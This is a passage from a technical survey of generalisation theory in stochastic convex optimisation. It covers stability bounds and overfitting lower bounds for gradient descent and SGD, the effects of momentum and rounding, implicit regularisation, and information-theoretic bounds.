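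A single artificial problem is weak evidence about the problems people solve in practice. Burla and Livni reply that stable algorithms learn every convex problem. This justifies studying the worst case, but it does not show how typical minimisers behave on ordinary data.

Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, study linear classification under two standard models. In one, the two classes are Gaussian clouds with different centres. In the other, the inputs are Gaussian and the labels follow a logistic model. The number of examples is a small fixed fraction of the dimension, and the signal strength is constant. With high probability, all but an exponentially small fraction of the directions that classify every training example correctly have nearly the same test error.

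That typical error is worse than the error of a simple linear program and, for a wide range of settings, worse than that of gradient descent on the logistic loss. Efficient algorithms find good solutions, but a random choice almost never would. The dimension-free guarantee for linear predictions is not useful here, because the inputs have length about √d and n is smaller than d.

Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney had earlier concluded that good classifiers are abundant among those that fit the training data. Chen and El Alaoui trace their different conclusion to an assumption in the earlier analysis that holds only if the distance between the two class centres grows with the dimension. In their own results, too, the typical solution improves as the signal gets stronger or the number of examples per dimension rises.

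*The Fourth Quadrant* gives an example in linear regression where fitting the data at all closely is harmful for a large class of predictors. Each input has one signal coordinate with variance s and d nuisance coordinates with variance 1, and the label is the signal coordinate divided by √s. Suppose that s = 100 and d = 1,000, and that the learner has a single training example with label 1, whose nuisance part has squared length d. The learner predicts with a multiple of the training input, as gradient descent from zero would. The multiple that fits the example exactly has a test error of 0.83, barely better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The multiple with the lowest test error, 0.09, has a training error of 81.

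This happens because the training input consists mostly of nuisance coordinates. Giving the signal its proper weight also magnifies the nuisance part, which makes the prediction on the training example far too large. Fresh inputs have unrelated nuisance coordinates, so the effect on them is much smaller. The same conflict persists with more examples, as long as n is well above d/s² and well below d/s.

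Unlike Burla and Livni's problem, this one has an exact fit that generalises perfectly, namely the predictor that uses only the signal coordinate. But that predictor is not a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent started from zero cannot reach it.

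## Gradient descent: stable settings and overfitting settings

Gradient descent follows the slope of the training loss down from a fixed starting point. It is far more common than Feldman's search for an unseen vector, which no practical software uses. Gradient descent can reach points that overfit just as badly, but only for some step sizes and training times.

Full-batch gradient descent starts at w₁ = 0 and repeats the step

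w_{t+1} = Π(w_t − ηg_t).

Here g_t is a subgradient of F_S at w_t, η is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the unit ball to the nearest point of the ball. Every step uses all n examples. After T steps, the algorithm returns the average of the points it visited.

To bound its optimisation error, let u be a minimiser of F_S. Projection onto the ball never increases the distance to u, and g_t has length at most 1, so

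‖w_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖w_t − u‖² − 2η⟨g_t, w_t − u⟩ + η².

By the subgradient inequality, the inner product is at least F_S(w_t) − F_S(u). The squared distance to u starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0. Adding up the T inequalities therefore gives

optimisation error ≤ 1/(2ηT) + η/2,

first for the average of the values F_S(w_t), and then by convexity for the averaged point. Livni notes that the order η + 1/(ηT) is the best possible guarantee, even with one parameter. With η = 1/√T the bound is 1/√T, which gives the earlier figure of about 1/ε² steps for an ε-minimiser.

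### How far two runs drift apart

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) bounded the uniform stability of gradient descent for losses with kinks in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*. Suppose we run the algorithm on two samples that differ in one example. Let δ_t be the distance between the points w_t and w′_t of the two runs, and let g_t and g′_t be the subgradients there. Then

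δ_{t+1}² ≤ δ_t² − 2η⟨g_t − g′_t, w_t − w′_t⟩ + η²‖g_t − g′_t‖².

If both subgradients belonged to the same convex function, the inner product could not be negative. The example that differs changes a subgradient by at most 2/n, so the inner product is at least −2δ_t/n. The last term is at most 4η². Therefore

δ_{t+1}² ≤ δ_t² + 4ηδ_t/n + 4η².

Let D be the largest distance between the runs. Adding up the steps gives D² ≤ 4η²T + (4ηT/n)D, which implies that D ≤ 2η√T + 4ηT/n. The averages of the two runs are no further apart than D, and the losses are 1-Lipschitz, so

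γ ≤ 2η√T + 4ηT/n.

The ηT/n term comes from the example that differs between the two datasets. The η√T term comes from kinks, which can separate the runs even when both take a step on the same function. For example, suppose the function is |w|, the runs are at 0.001 and −0.001, and η = 0.1. After one step they are at −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them has grown from 0.002 to 0.198.

With one parameter this growth can't continue for long, but in high dimensions each step can add a separation in a new direction. Bassily and colleagues use this to show that the bound is sharp up to a constant. In a construction of this type, one kind of example has the loss

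max{0, w₁ − ν, …, w_d − ν},

where ν is tiny. If all n examples are of this kind, the run never leaves the origin. Now replace one of them with an example whose loss falls slightly as every coordinate increases. The first step raises all the coordinates a little above ν, and they tie for the maximum. The next step can lower the first coordinate by about η, the one after that the second coordinate, and so on. After T steps the run is about η√T from the origin, provided there are enough coordinates.

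This example depends on starting exactly at the origin. Bassily and colleagues point out that a run from a random starting point would avoid the kinks, and they leave open whether another example would work against randomised algorithms.

### Why smoothness removes the first term

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) had already studied smooth losses in *Train faster, generalize better*. Their theorem is about stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example per step, but the argument also covers the full-batch method. The gradients of a convex β-smooth function satisfy

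⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ ≥ (1/β)‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖².

After a step from u and a step from v on the same function, the squared distance between the two points has therefore changed by at most

(η² − 2η/β)‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²,

which is zero or negative when η ≤ 2/β. Only the example that differs can push the runs apart, by at most 2η/n per step, so γ ≤ 2ηT/n.

With T = n and η = 1/√n, the expected excess risk is at most 3/√n in any dimension. The condition on η allows β to be as large as 2√n, so the theorem covers losses whose gradients change quickly, such as |w − z| with its kink rounded off over an interval of width 1/√n.

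If the losses are also λ-strongly convex and η ≤ 1/β, each step on the same function shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ηλ. The contributions of the differing example then add up to at most 2/(λn), however many steps are run. The exact minimiser of a strongly convex training loss has the same stability bound.

### Two settings with the same travel distance

For losses with kinks, adding the optimisation error to the stability bound gives

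expected excess risk ≤ 1/(2ηT) + η/2 + 2η√T + 4ηT/n.

The usual choice η = 1/√T minimises the optimisation error, but the term 2η√T is then 2, which makes the bound vacuous.

Bassily and colleagues show that taking many small steps avoids the problem. With T = n² and η = n^(−3/2), the four terms are 1/(2√n), η/2 (which is negligible), 2/√n and 4/√n. The expected excess risk is therefore of order 1/√n, the best possible rate. Gradient descent is also deterministic, so the high-probability bounds for uniformly stable algorithms apply to it directly.

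For n = 10,000, the bounds compare as follows.

| Steps T | Step size η | Optimisation error | Stability γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 10,000 | n^(−1/2) = 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.04 |
| n = 10,000 | n^(−3/4)/2 = 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| n² = 100,000,000 | n^(−3/2) = 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

The runs in the top and bottom rows can both travel a total distance of ηT = 100, but in steps of different sizes. The middle row shows the best compromise for T = n. Its total bound is about 2n^(−1/4), so reaching an excess risk of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples.

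In this analysis, every constant step size requires a long run. An optimisation error of order 1/√n requires ηT to be at least of order √n, while stability requires η√T to be at most of order 1/√n. Dividing the first condition by the second gives √T of order n or more, and so T of order n² or more. Since each step uses all n examples, the stable setting takes n³ single-example gradient evaluations, or 10¹² for n = 10,000.

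### Lower bounds from log d to d

A vacuous stability bound does not prove that gradient descent overfits, since the minimiser in the linear example learned well despite having γ = 2. To show overfitting, we need a problem where gradient descent ends at a point with high population risk.

*SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) constructs such a problem. It combines the older coordinate construction, where the bad minimisers lie along coordinates that no example shows, with a term whose kinks can steer each step along a chosen coordinate. A third, very small term favours the unseen coordinates. This term can act on one example at a time, because a single example that shows a coordinate is enough to rule that coordinate out. With T = n and η = 1/√n, the excess risk stays above a positive constant. But the dimension d is exponential in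 n, so the result shows only that about log d examples are needed.

As the title indicates, adding a penalty to the training loss does not solve the problem. This may seem to contradict the guarantee for regularised minimisation, but that guarantee is for the exact minimiser. With λ = 2/√n, gradient descent with suitable step sizes and averaging reaches an optimisation error of about 2/(λT). By strong convexity, its distance from the regularised minimiser is then at most about

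2/(λ√T) = √(n/T).

After n steps this bound is 1, so the run may still be far from the stable point. It takes about n² steps to reduce the bound to 1/√n.

Feldman's nearly orthogonal vectors need far fewer dimensions, but they are harder to combine with steering. Whether a vector is unseen depends on the whole sample, so no single example identifies an unseen vector. The vectors also overlap, so steps towards one candidate can interfere with progress towards another.

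Schliserman and colleagues avoid the interference by placing T copies of Feldman's construction in perpendicular subspaces. An additional convex term makes gradient descent take one step of length η in each copy in turn. Because the steps are perpendicular, they cover a total distance of η√T. For T = n, the construction uses about 180n² dimensions, so it shows that gradient descent in d dimensions can need on the order of √d examples to avoid overfitting. The losses are differentiable, so the result does not depend on a choice of subgradient.

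Livni then reduced the dimension to order n, which means that the number of examples needed is at least proportional to d. For d = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the three lower bounds are about 20, 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples.

### How Livni's run finds the bad point

Livni adds one coordinate x to Feldman's problem and assigns a number α(z) to each possible example z, chosen so that different samples have different averages of α. The loss gains a small term proportional to α(z)x, which gives the training loss a slope in x proportional to the sample's average. The first step of gradient descent therefore changes x by an amount that identifies the sample. From then on, the current iterate determines which vectors are unseen, and later steps can depend on this information.

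The steering term is a function of the other coordinates:

N(w) = max{0, −wᵢ for every i, wⱼ − wᵢ for every i < j}.

At the origin all of its entries tie, so the negative of any coordinate direction is a subgradient, and a step can raise any coordinate by η. Livni's rule raises only coordinates where the chosen unseen vector v is nonzero. If two neighbours among these coordinates are equal and positive, the next step moves η from the later one to the earlier one. Otherwise it raises the first of these coordinates that is still zero.

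With three coordinates, measured in units of η, the run passes through

(1,0,0), (1,1,0), (2,0,0), (2,1,0), (2,1,1), (2,2,0), (3,1,0), (3,1,1), (3,2,0), (3,2,1).

Every step is perpendicular to the current position, so the squared distance from the origin grows by at least η² each time. After T steps the iterate is at least η√T from the origin. If the rule could only raise coordinates from zero, it would have to stop after three steps. With d coordinates the run can continue for about d³/6 steps, so T steps are possible even when d is much smaller than T.

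Feldman's part of the loss stays flat on the training examples throughout the run, because its constant threshold is just high enough that no vector in the training sets has a larger inner product with any iterate. The inner product of the final average with v exceeds the threshold, so the average has a higher loss on fresh examples that contain v.

The last step is to make the construction independent of which subgradient is chosen at ties. Only finitely many samples are possible, so Livni can list every point that any run might visit and the gradient needed there. The final loss is the maximum of the corresponding tangent planes. A slight curvature in x makes each plane the only maximum at its own point, so the loss has only one subgradient there. Gradient descent then follows the planned path under any subgradient rule.

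With probability at least 1/2, the excess risk is at least

(1/139,264) · min{d/(1032n), 1} · min{η√T, 1}

for T up to d³/136. The factor d/n comes from making each vector rarer in the training sets, as in Feldman's lower bound for small ε. With η = 1/√T and T up to order n^(3/2), Livni obtains an excess risk of order

d/n + 1/√n,

capped at a constant. For T of order n or more, this matches the upper bound for an arbitrary near-minimiser up to logarithms, so gradient descent in this setting has no worst-case advantage over the worst ERM.

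The explicit constant is tiny, partly because the final average exceeds the threshold by only about 2%. After we rescale the 4-Lipschitz losses, the guarantee of 2/√n for regularised minimisation falls below Livni's lower bound only when n exceeds about 1.2 trillion. The theorem establishes how the number of examples must grow, but it is not evidence of visible overfitting at ordinary sample sizes.

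### Very long training

When d is at least of order n + T^(1/3), Livni's result gives a lower bound of order η√T + 1/(ηT). This bound alone can be made arbitrarily small by training for longer with suitably smaller steps. The upper bound also contains ηT/n, which grows with training time. For several years it was unclear whether this term reflected real overfitting, because earlier constructions showed such overfitting only after exponentially long training.

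Without the projection onto the ball, a single parameter is enough to produce a gap of this size. Let the loss be zw, where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let z̄ be the sample mean. After T steps, the last point is −ηTz̄. Its training loss is −ηTz̄² and its population risk is zero, so the expected gap is ηT/n. If w is restricted to the interval from −1 to 1, however, the gap is at most of order 1/√n. Burla and Livni regard the unconstrained example as a sign that learning is ill-posed when losses are unbounded, and they prove their own lower bound for projected gradient descent.

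Their result is that for ηT > √n there is a problem in 6n dimensions where, with probability at least 1/2, the excess risk is at least of order

√(ηT/n^(3/2)),

again capped at a constant. The proof reuses the construction in which a link between two blocks of parameters turns a record of the sample into a codeword that overfits it. During training, the message block moves towards the record, and the link pulls the code block towards the bad codeword by about ηκ per step, where κ is the strength of the pull. Over the whole run the code block moves about κηT.

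As before, if the pull is too strong, the link selects the wrong codeword. Replacing 1/λ with ηT in the earlier calculation for curvature λ shows that the largest κ that avoids this is of order 1/√(ηT · n^(3/2)). Multiplying this κ by ηT gives the bound above.

With n = 10,000 and constants ignored, the lower bound is 0.03 at ηT = 1,000, and the term ηT/n gives an upper bound of 0.1. At ηT = 10,000, the lower bound is 0.1 and the upper bound is 1. The two bounds are equal at the ends of the range, where ηT is √n or n^(3/2).

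### Settled and unsettled regimes

The upper and lower bounds now match over much of the range of step sizes and training times. The table applies when d is at least of order n + T^(1/3). It omits constant factors, and every entry is capped at a constant.

| Setting | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|
| T ≤ n² | η√T + 1/(ηT) |
| T > n² and ηT ≤ √n | η√T + 1/(ηT) |
| T > n² and √n < ηT < n^(3/2) | between η√T + √(ηT/n^(3/2)) and η√T + ηT/n |
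| ηT ≥ n^(3/2) | constant |

The term ηT/n makes no difference when T ≤ n², because it is then at most η√T, or when ηT ≤ √n, because it is then at most 1/(ηT). The unsettled regime therefore consists of runs with more than n² very small steps.

Established results also show that the long run in the stable setting is unavoidable. For a given number of steps T, the best step size makes η√T + 1/(ηT) of order T^(−1/4), so in high dimensions gradient descent needs about 1/ε⁴ steps to reach an excess risk of ε, and about n² steps to match the optimal rate of 1/√n. Amir, Carmon, Koren and Livni extended this requirement to every method that uses only gradients of the full training loss, though in exponentially many dimensions.

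Livni asks whether gradient descent can learn without dependence on the dimension when ηT/n stays above a constant, so that the stability bound does not tend to zero. The 2026 lower bound rules this out once ηT reaches n^(3/2). At ηT = n, the lower bound is only n^(−1/4), which tends to zero, so gradient descent might still learn at this setting despite being unstable.

When d is smaller than n, another gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. Livni's lower bound multiplies d/n by η√T, while each known upper bound uses only one of these factors. For example, when n = 10,000, d = 1,000, T = 1,000,000 and η = 0.0001, stability and the theorem for arbitrary near-minimisers each give an upper bound of about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the lower bound is about 0.01. A stable algorithm in a low dimension may therefore do better than either upper bound guarantees.

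For smooth losses, the upper bound is of order η + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n. It guarantees the optimal rate when ηT is about √n, but gives no useful guarantee once ηT reaches n. Livni asks how many examples gradient descent needs beyond that point if its optimisation error is small. Feldman's smooth construction shows that bad minimisers exist, but not that gradient descent reaches them. Burla and Livni's lower bound does not apply either, because their losses are not smooth.

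### Acceleration and momentum

Nesterov's accelerated gradient method takes each gradient step from a point ahead of the current one, in the direction of the last update. On smooth convex losses, its optimisation error after T steps falls like 1/T², compared with 1/T for gradient descent with a constant step size.

For quadratic losses, Chen and colleagues proved in 2018 that the accelerated method's γ grows like T²/n, and they conjectured the same for all smooth convex losses. At this rate, acceleration would not reduce accuracy. With n = 10⁸, ignoring constants, the optimisation error and γ would both be 1/√n after 100 steps of the accelerated method, while ordinary gradient descent would need 10,000 steps to reach the same values.

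In *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, Attia and Koren (2021) disproved the conjecture by constructing smooth convex losses for which the effect of replacing one example grows exponentially with the number of steps. A difference of order 1/n can reach a constant size after about log n steps, long before ordinary gradient descent becomes unstable. This does not happen with quadratic losses, because their gradients are linear in w and the difference between two runs therefore follows the same linear rule everywhere. *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability* (2026) analyses accelerated methods in the easier case of strongly convex quadratics.

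This growth in γ removes the usual proof that the accelerated method generalises, but does not show that its excess risk is high.

Lei and colleagues obtain a positive result for stochastic gradient descent with momentum, where each step also includes a decaying sum of earlier gradients. A parameter β between 0 and 1, unrelated to smoothness, sets how slowly the sum decays. For smooth convex losses and a fixed β, their stability bound is worse than the one without momentum by a factor of order

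1/(1 − β)^(3/2).

This is about 32 for β = 0.9 and 1,000 for β = 0.99. With suitable step sizes, the expected excess risk still falls like 1/√n.

This is consistent with Attia and Koren's result for two reasons. Lei and colleagues keep β fixed, whereas the classical accelerated method lets it approach 1 as training continues. They also use a weaker notion than uniform stability, the average squared distance between outputs on random samples. Under that notion, they prove a bound that grows only polynomially with T, even for the classical schedule.

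### Rounded parameters

The stability proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store parameters to a limited precision. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) studies the consequences in a model where the algorithm rounds every update to a multiple of a fixed spacing Δ.

The main example is again linear. Let z be 0 or 1, let the loss be −zw, and set η = Δ. The exact update is Δz̄, where z̄ is the fraction of ones in the sample. Rounding to the nearest multiple of Δ changes the update to Δ if z̄ is above 1/2 and to 0 if z̄ is below 1/2. With 101 examples, replacing a one with a zero can reduce the number of ones from 51 to 50. Then w stays at 0 instead of reaching TΔ, so γ is at least TΔ, however large the sample.

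As in the earlier linear examples, the expected gap is much smaller than γ because near-ties are uncommon. If z is a fair coin toss, the gap for n = 101 is about 0.020TΔ, compared with 0.0025TΔ in exact arithmetic. Shin and Park show more generally that rounding to the nearest multiple can increase the gap of gradient descent on smooth convex losses from order ηT/n to order ηT/√n. They prove a matching upper bound when there are only two possible examples. Uniform stability cannot give this bound, because γ does not shrink with n.

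Stochastic gradient descent is less sensitive to this kind of rounding. For fixed η and Δ, its uniform stability is of order T/n with one parameter and T²/n in higher dimensions. Rounding up or down at random, so that the result is correct on average, stops a single example from shifting every update in the same direction. But the random errors can make the gap grow with the dimension d. In Shin and Park's lower bound, it grows in proportion to d^(1/4) after a single step.

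## Stochastic gradient descent in the first pass and after it

For losses with kinks, full-batch gradient descent needs about n² steps to guarantee an excess risk of order 1/√n, and each step uses all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gives the same guarantee after n steps that use one example each. This guarantee holds for a single pass through the data and can fail after a second pass with the same step size.

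One-pass SGD starts at w₁ = 0 and takes the examples in order. At step t it computes a subgradient g_t of the loss f(·, z_t) at the current point w_t and moves to

w_{t+1} = Π(w_t − ηg_t),

with η and Π as before. It returns the average w̄ of w₁, …, w_n.

### Why one pass is enough

The first half of the proof works for any sequence of convex 1-Lipschitz losses, random or not. The calculation for the optimisation error of full-batch gradient descent carries over, with w* as the comparison point and f(·, z_t) in place of F_S at step t. After n steps it gives

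Σ [f(w_t, z_t) − f(w*, z_t)] ≤ 1/(2η) + ηn/2.

The sum on the left is the regret, the extra loss from using w_t instead of w* on each example as it arrives.

The second half uses the freshness of each example. The point w_t depends only on z₁, …, z_{t−1}, so z_t is a new example for it, and the mean of f(w_t, z_t) equals the mean of F(w_t). Taking expectations, dividing by n and using the convexity of F, we get

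E[F(w̄)] − F(w*) ≤ 1/(2ηn) + η/2.

With η = 1/√n, the right-hand side is 1/√n in any dimension. For n = 10,000 it is 0.01, half the bound for regularised minimisation. The result goes back to Nemirovski and Yudin (1983). *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) takes it as the standard guarantee for SGD.

The proof uses neither stability nor the training loss of w̄. Each term f(w_t, z_t) is the loss of an intermediate point on an example that the algorithm has not yet used. The individual losses don't have to be convex, as Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021) point out in *SGD*. Convexity of F is enough, because the mean of g_t given the past is then a subgradient of F.

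### Low risk with a high training loss

Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, construct convex problems where the training loss of w̄ exceeds the minimum by order η√n, for η up to 1/√n. At the usual step size, of order 1/√n, this excess is a constant, and so is the size of the gap between training and population loss.

The construction resembles the older example with switched-on coordinates, except that each coordinate is now on with only a tiny probability. The main term of the loss is again the norm of w restricted to the coordinates that are on. At each step, a second term selects a coordinate that was on in all the earlier examples and makes SGD move a distance η along it. Because the choice depends only on earlier examples, this coordinate is almost certainly off in all later ones, so no later step reverses the move.

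The final point therefore has entries of size η in about n coordinates. A large share of these coordinates are active in a typical training example, so its loss is of order η√n. Probably none of them are active in a fresh example, which makes the population risk almost zero.

It is extremely unusual for a coordinate that is rarely on to be on in many successive examples, so the construction needs at least 2^(4n log n) dimensions to contain enough such coordinates. For n = 20 examples, this bound has more than 70 digits. Schliserman and colleagues used Feldman's nearly orthogonal vectors to reduce the dimension to order n², and their losses are differentiable.

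In 2025, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni reduced the required dimension to order n log n in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. In their construction, the run stays at the origin for the first n/16 steps, then moves towards a vector that every example used in those steps contains and no later example does. Because of its constants, this construction needs fewer dimensions than the previous one only when n is more than a few thousand. The dimension cannot grow more slowly than n, since uniform convergence would then keep the gap between empirical and population risk small.

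The gap can be large in only one direction. On average, the minimum training loss is at most 2/√n below F(w*), as the analysis of regularised minimisation showed. The population risk of w̄ is on average at most 1/√n above F(w*). Therefore

E[F(w̄) − F_S(w̄)] ≤ 3/√n.

One-pass SGD can underfit the training data badly, but it can't fit the data much better than it predicts new examples. This limit requires every loss to be convex. Koren and colleagues show that if only F is convex, the population risk can exceed the training loss by order η²n.

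Adding a penalty doesn't prevent the underfitting either, since it leaves the gap at each point unchanged. For a λ-strongly convex version of the problem with step sizes 1/(λt), Koren and colleagues obtain a gap of order 1/(λ√n). Reducing it to order 1/√n would require λ to be of order 1, a penalty strong enough to spoil the fit.

These examples rule out any general proof that bounds the excess risk of one-pass SGD by showing that its training loss and its gap are both small. Uniform convergence fails on every set that contains the output, even a set chosen after seeing the sample. Even the weakest form of stability fails, because the exchange argument shows that the size of the expected gap equals the average effect of replacing one example, which here is as large as the worst-case bound on γ.

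Losses that are β-smooth with β ≤ 2/η are an exception. For these, the argument of Hardt and colleagues gives γ ≤ 2η after a single pass. At the usual step size this is 2/√n, so the expected gap is small. The bound does not apply to the differentiable losses of Schliserman and colleagues, because their gradients change much faster than the smoothness condition allows.

### The second pass

Multi-pass SGD goes through the same n examples K times, for a total of T = nK steps, and may shuffle them before each pass. From the second pass onwards the examples are no longer fresh, so the proof above stops working. Vansover-Hager and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail as well. For every K from 2 to n², they construct a problem in 512n + 1 dimensions where, with probability at least 1/2, the excess risk after K passes is of order at least

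η√T + 1/(ηT),

capped at a constant. This holds for any order of the examples in each pass. If η = 1/√n and T = 2n, the first term is √2, so one extra pass can raise the excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant.

The loss adapts Livni's construction for gradient descent. During the first pass, the run stays essentially at the origin, where the population risk is lowest, while the extra coordinate records one example per step. This record determines the whole sample, and therefore an unseen vector, only after n steps. In the second pass, the steering term moves the run towards that vector.

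Full-batch gradient descent can start moving towards an unseen vector after one step, because that step uses the whole sample. SGD can't do this during its first pass. If it moved towards a vector missing from the examples so far, the next example would be independent of that choice and would contain the vector with probability 1/2. Examples containing the vector would push SGD back once it had moved far enough for the vector to raise the population risk. In the second pass, none of the remaining examples contains the chosen vector, so nothing pushes SGD back.

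Vansover-Hager and colleagues also prove an upper bound with the same three terms as for full-batch gradient descent, η√T + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n, so the two bounds match for up to n passes. For two or more passes, the best step size is of order T^(−3/4), and the worst-case excess risk is again of order T^(−1/4). For n = 10,000, ignoring constants:

| Passes | Best step size | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
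| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

In the worst case, stochastic gradient descent needs n passes with very small steps to get back to the accuracy of a single pass. The last row has the same step size and number of steps as the stable setting of full-batch gradient descent, but each step takes 1/n of the computation.

The constants in the lower bound are again small. After two passes at the usual step size, the proof gives an excess risk of about 0.003 for 4-Lipschitz losses. The general one-pass guarantee for such losses, 8.5/√n, falls below that figure only when n exceeds about 7 million.

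### Drawing examples with replacement

Another version of SGD draws a random training example at each step, independently of earlier draws, so some examples repeat before others have appeared. Koren and colleagues prove that after n steps, a suitably weighted average of the iterates still has excess risk of order 1/√n.

At step t, the draw is an unused example with probability at least 1 − (t − 1)/n, and the freshness argument then applies. Otherwise, the draw repeats one of the m examples already used. Repeats can add only a small error, because no point has an expected average loss on those m examples that is more than 2/√m below that of w*. The weights in the average decrease with t because fresh draws become rarer.

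The argument extends to runs of cn steps for any fixed c. After cn steps, a fraction of about e^(−c) of the examples is still unused, which keeps the excess risk of the plain average at order e^c/√n. For example, after 2n steps about 14% of the examples are unused, and the excess risk is of order 1/√n. Two shuffled passes also take 2n steps but can leave a constant excess risk.

This advantage ends once the algorithm has drawn every example at least once, which takes about n ln n steps, or 92,000 for n = 10,000. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that the lower bound η√T + 1/(ηT) holds with probability at least 1/4 once the algorithm has taken about twice that many steps.

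Drawing examples independently also reduces the training loss faster than shuffling them when losses have kinks. With independent draws and a suitable step size, the optimisation error after nK steps is of order 1/√(nK). For shuffled passes, Koren and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound of order n^(−1/4)K^(−3/4) for every step size. After one pass over 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, these expressions equal 0.01 for independent draws and 0.1 for shuffled passes.

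### When extra passes help

People often train for many passes because doing so lowers the test error. This is compatible with the worst-case theorem, which shows only that extra passes are harmful on some problems. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows that they can help in linear regression. When the curvature of F differs greatly between directions, one pass can be arbitrarily far from the best achievable rate under any of the step-size schedules considered. With enough passes and a suitable schedule, SGD reaches that rate, σ²d/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the label noise.

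Kale and colleagues give a method that can benefit from extra passes with little danger of doing worse. It runs k passes on half of the sample and, after each pass, averages all the iterates so far. It then returns whichever of the k averages has the lowest loss on the other half. One of the candidates comes from a single pass, and choosing among k candidates adds only about √((log k)/n) to the excess risk, so the excess risk stays at order 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor. On some problems it falls to order 1/√(nk).

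Smoothness of the loss also prevents one extra pass from causing sudden overfitting, because the stability bound 2ηT/n is still of order 1/√n for a fixed number of passes at the usual step size. Lei and colleagues prove a guarantee for SGD with momentum that also covers runs of any length, if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

### Implicit regularisation

A popular explanation for the success of SGD is that it behaves as if the training objective contained a penalty r(w). This is correct for some linear problems, where r is the squared Euclidean norm. Dauber and colleagues tested whether it could hold for convex problems in general. If it does, no other point should have a lower penalty than SGD's output and a training loss that is no higher.

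Their basic example is a smooth function on the plane. Its minimisers form the half-line of points (α, 1) with α ≥ 0, and the function is

f(w) = ½ · min over v on the half-line of (u₁² + u₁u₂ + u₂²), with u = w − v.

The minimiser nearest the origin is (0, 1). Because of the mixed term u₁u₂, gradient descent from the origin first moves to the right. With very small steps it ends near (0.19, 1), so it does not reach the minimiser with the smallest Euclidean norm.

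A second function is half the squared distance to the whole line through these points. Gradient descent on it ends at (0, 1). Both endpoints minimise both functions. If r has different values at the two points, then on one of the functions gradient descent ends at the point with the higher penalty. If the values are equal and r is strongly convex, the midpoint has a lower penalty and is also a minimiser. So no strongly convex r can describe which minimiser gradient descent reaches on both functions. The same is true of SGD when every example has the same loss.

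Dauber and colleagues extend this to almost any fixed penalty r, but the gap between SGD's penalty and the lowest one then depends on r and can be tiny. So, as Kale and colleagues object, SGD could still approximately minimise a penalised objective.

The penalty might also depend on the distribution, though not on the sample. Dauber and colleagues also rule out strongly convex penalties of this kind when d is at least proportional to n. For any other penalty r, they consider the set of points whose training loss and penalty are both no higher than those of SGD's output. They construct a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/10, this set is so rich that an ERM restricted to it could overfit on some other convex problem.

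This last result is limited because it refers to another problem. On the original problem, every point in the set may generalise, and Dauber and colleagues note that their own examples are stable. The result shows that r alone is not enough to explain why SGD learns, though it could still be part of an explanation that also uses properties of the problem.

Kale and colleagues obtain a sharper separation by requiring only F to be convex. For every penalty chosen before the data arrive, there is a problem that SGD learns at the rate 1/√n while regularised minimisation has constant excess risk. In their example, 60% of losses on average are lengths and the rest are negative lengths. In high dimensions, some coordinate appears only in the negative lengths, and moving along it makes the training loss misleadingly low. A squared-norm penalty strong enough to prevent this move would also pull the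 solution away from w*.

The negative lengths are not convex, so this does not happen in SCO as defined here, where the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² always works. Within SCO, the underfitting examples are stronger evidence against implicit regularisation. In these examples, SGD's output has a training loss well above the minimum, so it can't be a nearly exact minimiser selected by a weak penalty. Burla and Livni's problem has only one minimiser, which overfits, so it rules out the related explanation that a successful algorithm works by selecting the right minimiser.

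### How much the output reveals about the sample

Information-theoretic bounds rest on the idea that an algorithm cannot overfit much if its output contains little information about its sample. The simplest ones use the mutual information between the output and the sample, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Livni proved in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) that accurate learning in SCO requires this quantity to grow with the dimension. Bounds based on it therefore can't explain the dimension-free guarantees of SGD and regularised minimisation.

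That result left a possible way out, since a single example in d dimensions can itself contain a number of bits proportional to d. Conditional mutual information (CMI) avoids this by counting examples rather than their contents. We draw n pairs of candidates and toss a coin for each pair to decide which candidate goes into the training sample. The CMI is the information that the output gives about the n tosses to someone who knows all the candidates, so each example contributes at most one bit. For 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball,

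expected gap ≤ √(8 · CMI/n).

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, showed that this bound and several related bounds do not give the optimal rate for gradient descent. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, extended the negative result to every accurate algorithm. If an algorithm reaches excess risk ε with high probability on every distribution, then its CMI is at least of order 1/ε² on some distribution in dimension of order n² log n.

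The best algorithms need only about 1/ε² examples. At that sample size, CMI/n is a constant, and so is the bound on the gap. Using this bound to certify a gap of ε would require on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples. For ε = 0.01, that is 10⁸ examples instead of 10⁴, ignoring constants.

In the problem behind this theorem, each z is a d-dimensional vector with entries ±1/√d, and the loss is −⟨w, z⟩. An accurate learner must output a w that points roughly towards the mean of z, and it can find that direction only by combining the training examples. Ignoring the projection, the last iterate of one-pass SGD is η times the sum of those examples.

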